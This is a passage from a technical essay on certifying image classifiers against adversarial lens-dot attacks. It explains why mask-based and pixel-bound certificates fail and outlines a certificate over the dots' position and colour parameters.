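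Masks do no better. PatchCleanser's proof requires the masked picture to be identical to a clean one, so a mask has to cover the faint edge of the dot as well as its centre. In the earlier example of a red dot on blue sky, with a peak opacity of 0.3, the dot changes the blue value by at least half a brightness level out to about 88 pixels from its centre, so a mask that covered the whole dot would hide most of the picture. For six dots, the defender would also have to check combinations of twelve masks, and a set of 36 masks has more than a billion such combinations.

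Both methods fail partly because they assume far too strong an attacker. They allow any colour at every changed pixel, whereas a lens dot adds a weak, smooth tint. A certificate that limits only the largest change to any pixel has the same problem, because a limit large enough to cover one dot would also allow many patterns that no lens can produce.

### What a lens certificate would have to bound

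A suitable certificate would cover the dots' parameters instead of the pixels. For a picture x with correct class y, it would have to prove that

C(π(x; θ)) = y for every θ in Θ,

where C(·) is the classifier's label, π is the blending formula and Θ contains every allowed number, position, colour, size, opacity and softness of the dots. If the last three are fixed, each dot has two numbers for its position and three for its colour. Six dots then have 30 parameters, while the picture has 150,528 values.

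For a single dot, a defender could build on Li and colleagues' search grid, which has 45 by 45 positions and ten colours. Any position within the grid is at most about 3.5 pixels from a grid point. At a peak opacity of 0.3 and a radius of 40, moving the dot one pixel changes its opacity at any point by at most 0.0064, so moving it 3.5 pixels changes no colour value by more than about 0.023. The defender would need to prove, for each of the 20,250 simulated pictures, that no L-infinity change of up to 0.023 alters the correct label. Together, these proofs would cover every position of the dot within the grid.

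That is still demanding, since 0.023 is about 6 on the 0-to-255 scale, above the usual ImageNet budget of 4. A grid with points one pixel apart would lower the 6 to about 1.2 but need roughly 25 times as many proofs. With six dots, even the coarse grid has far too many combinations to check one by one, so the defender would have to rule out whole regions of the parameter space at once, much as few-pixel verifiers handle blocks of pixels.

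The proof would also depend on the accuracy of the blending formula, which simplifies stray light and was fitted by Li and colleagues to a single camera. A certificate for a real camera would need ranges of opacity, size and softness that cover its aperture settings, and a margin for the largest difference between the formula's images and real photographs. Measurements can estimate that margin but cannot prove it, so the guarantee for the physical camera would still depend on their accuracy.
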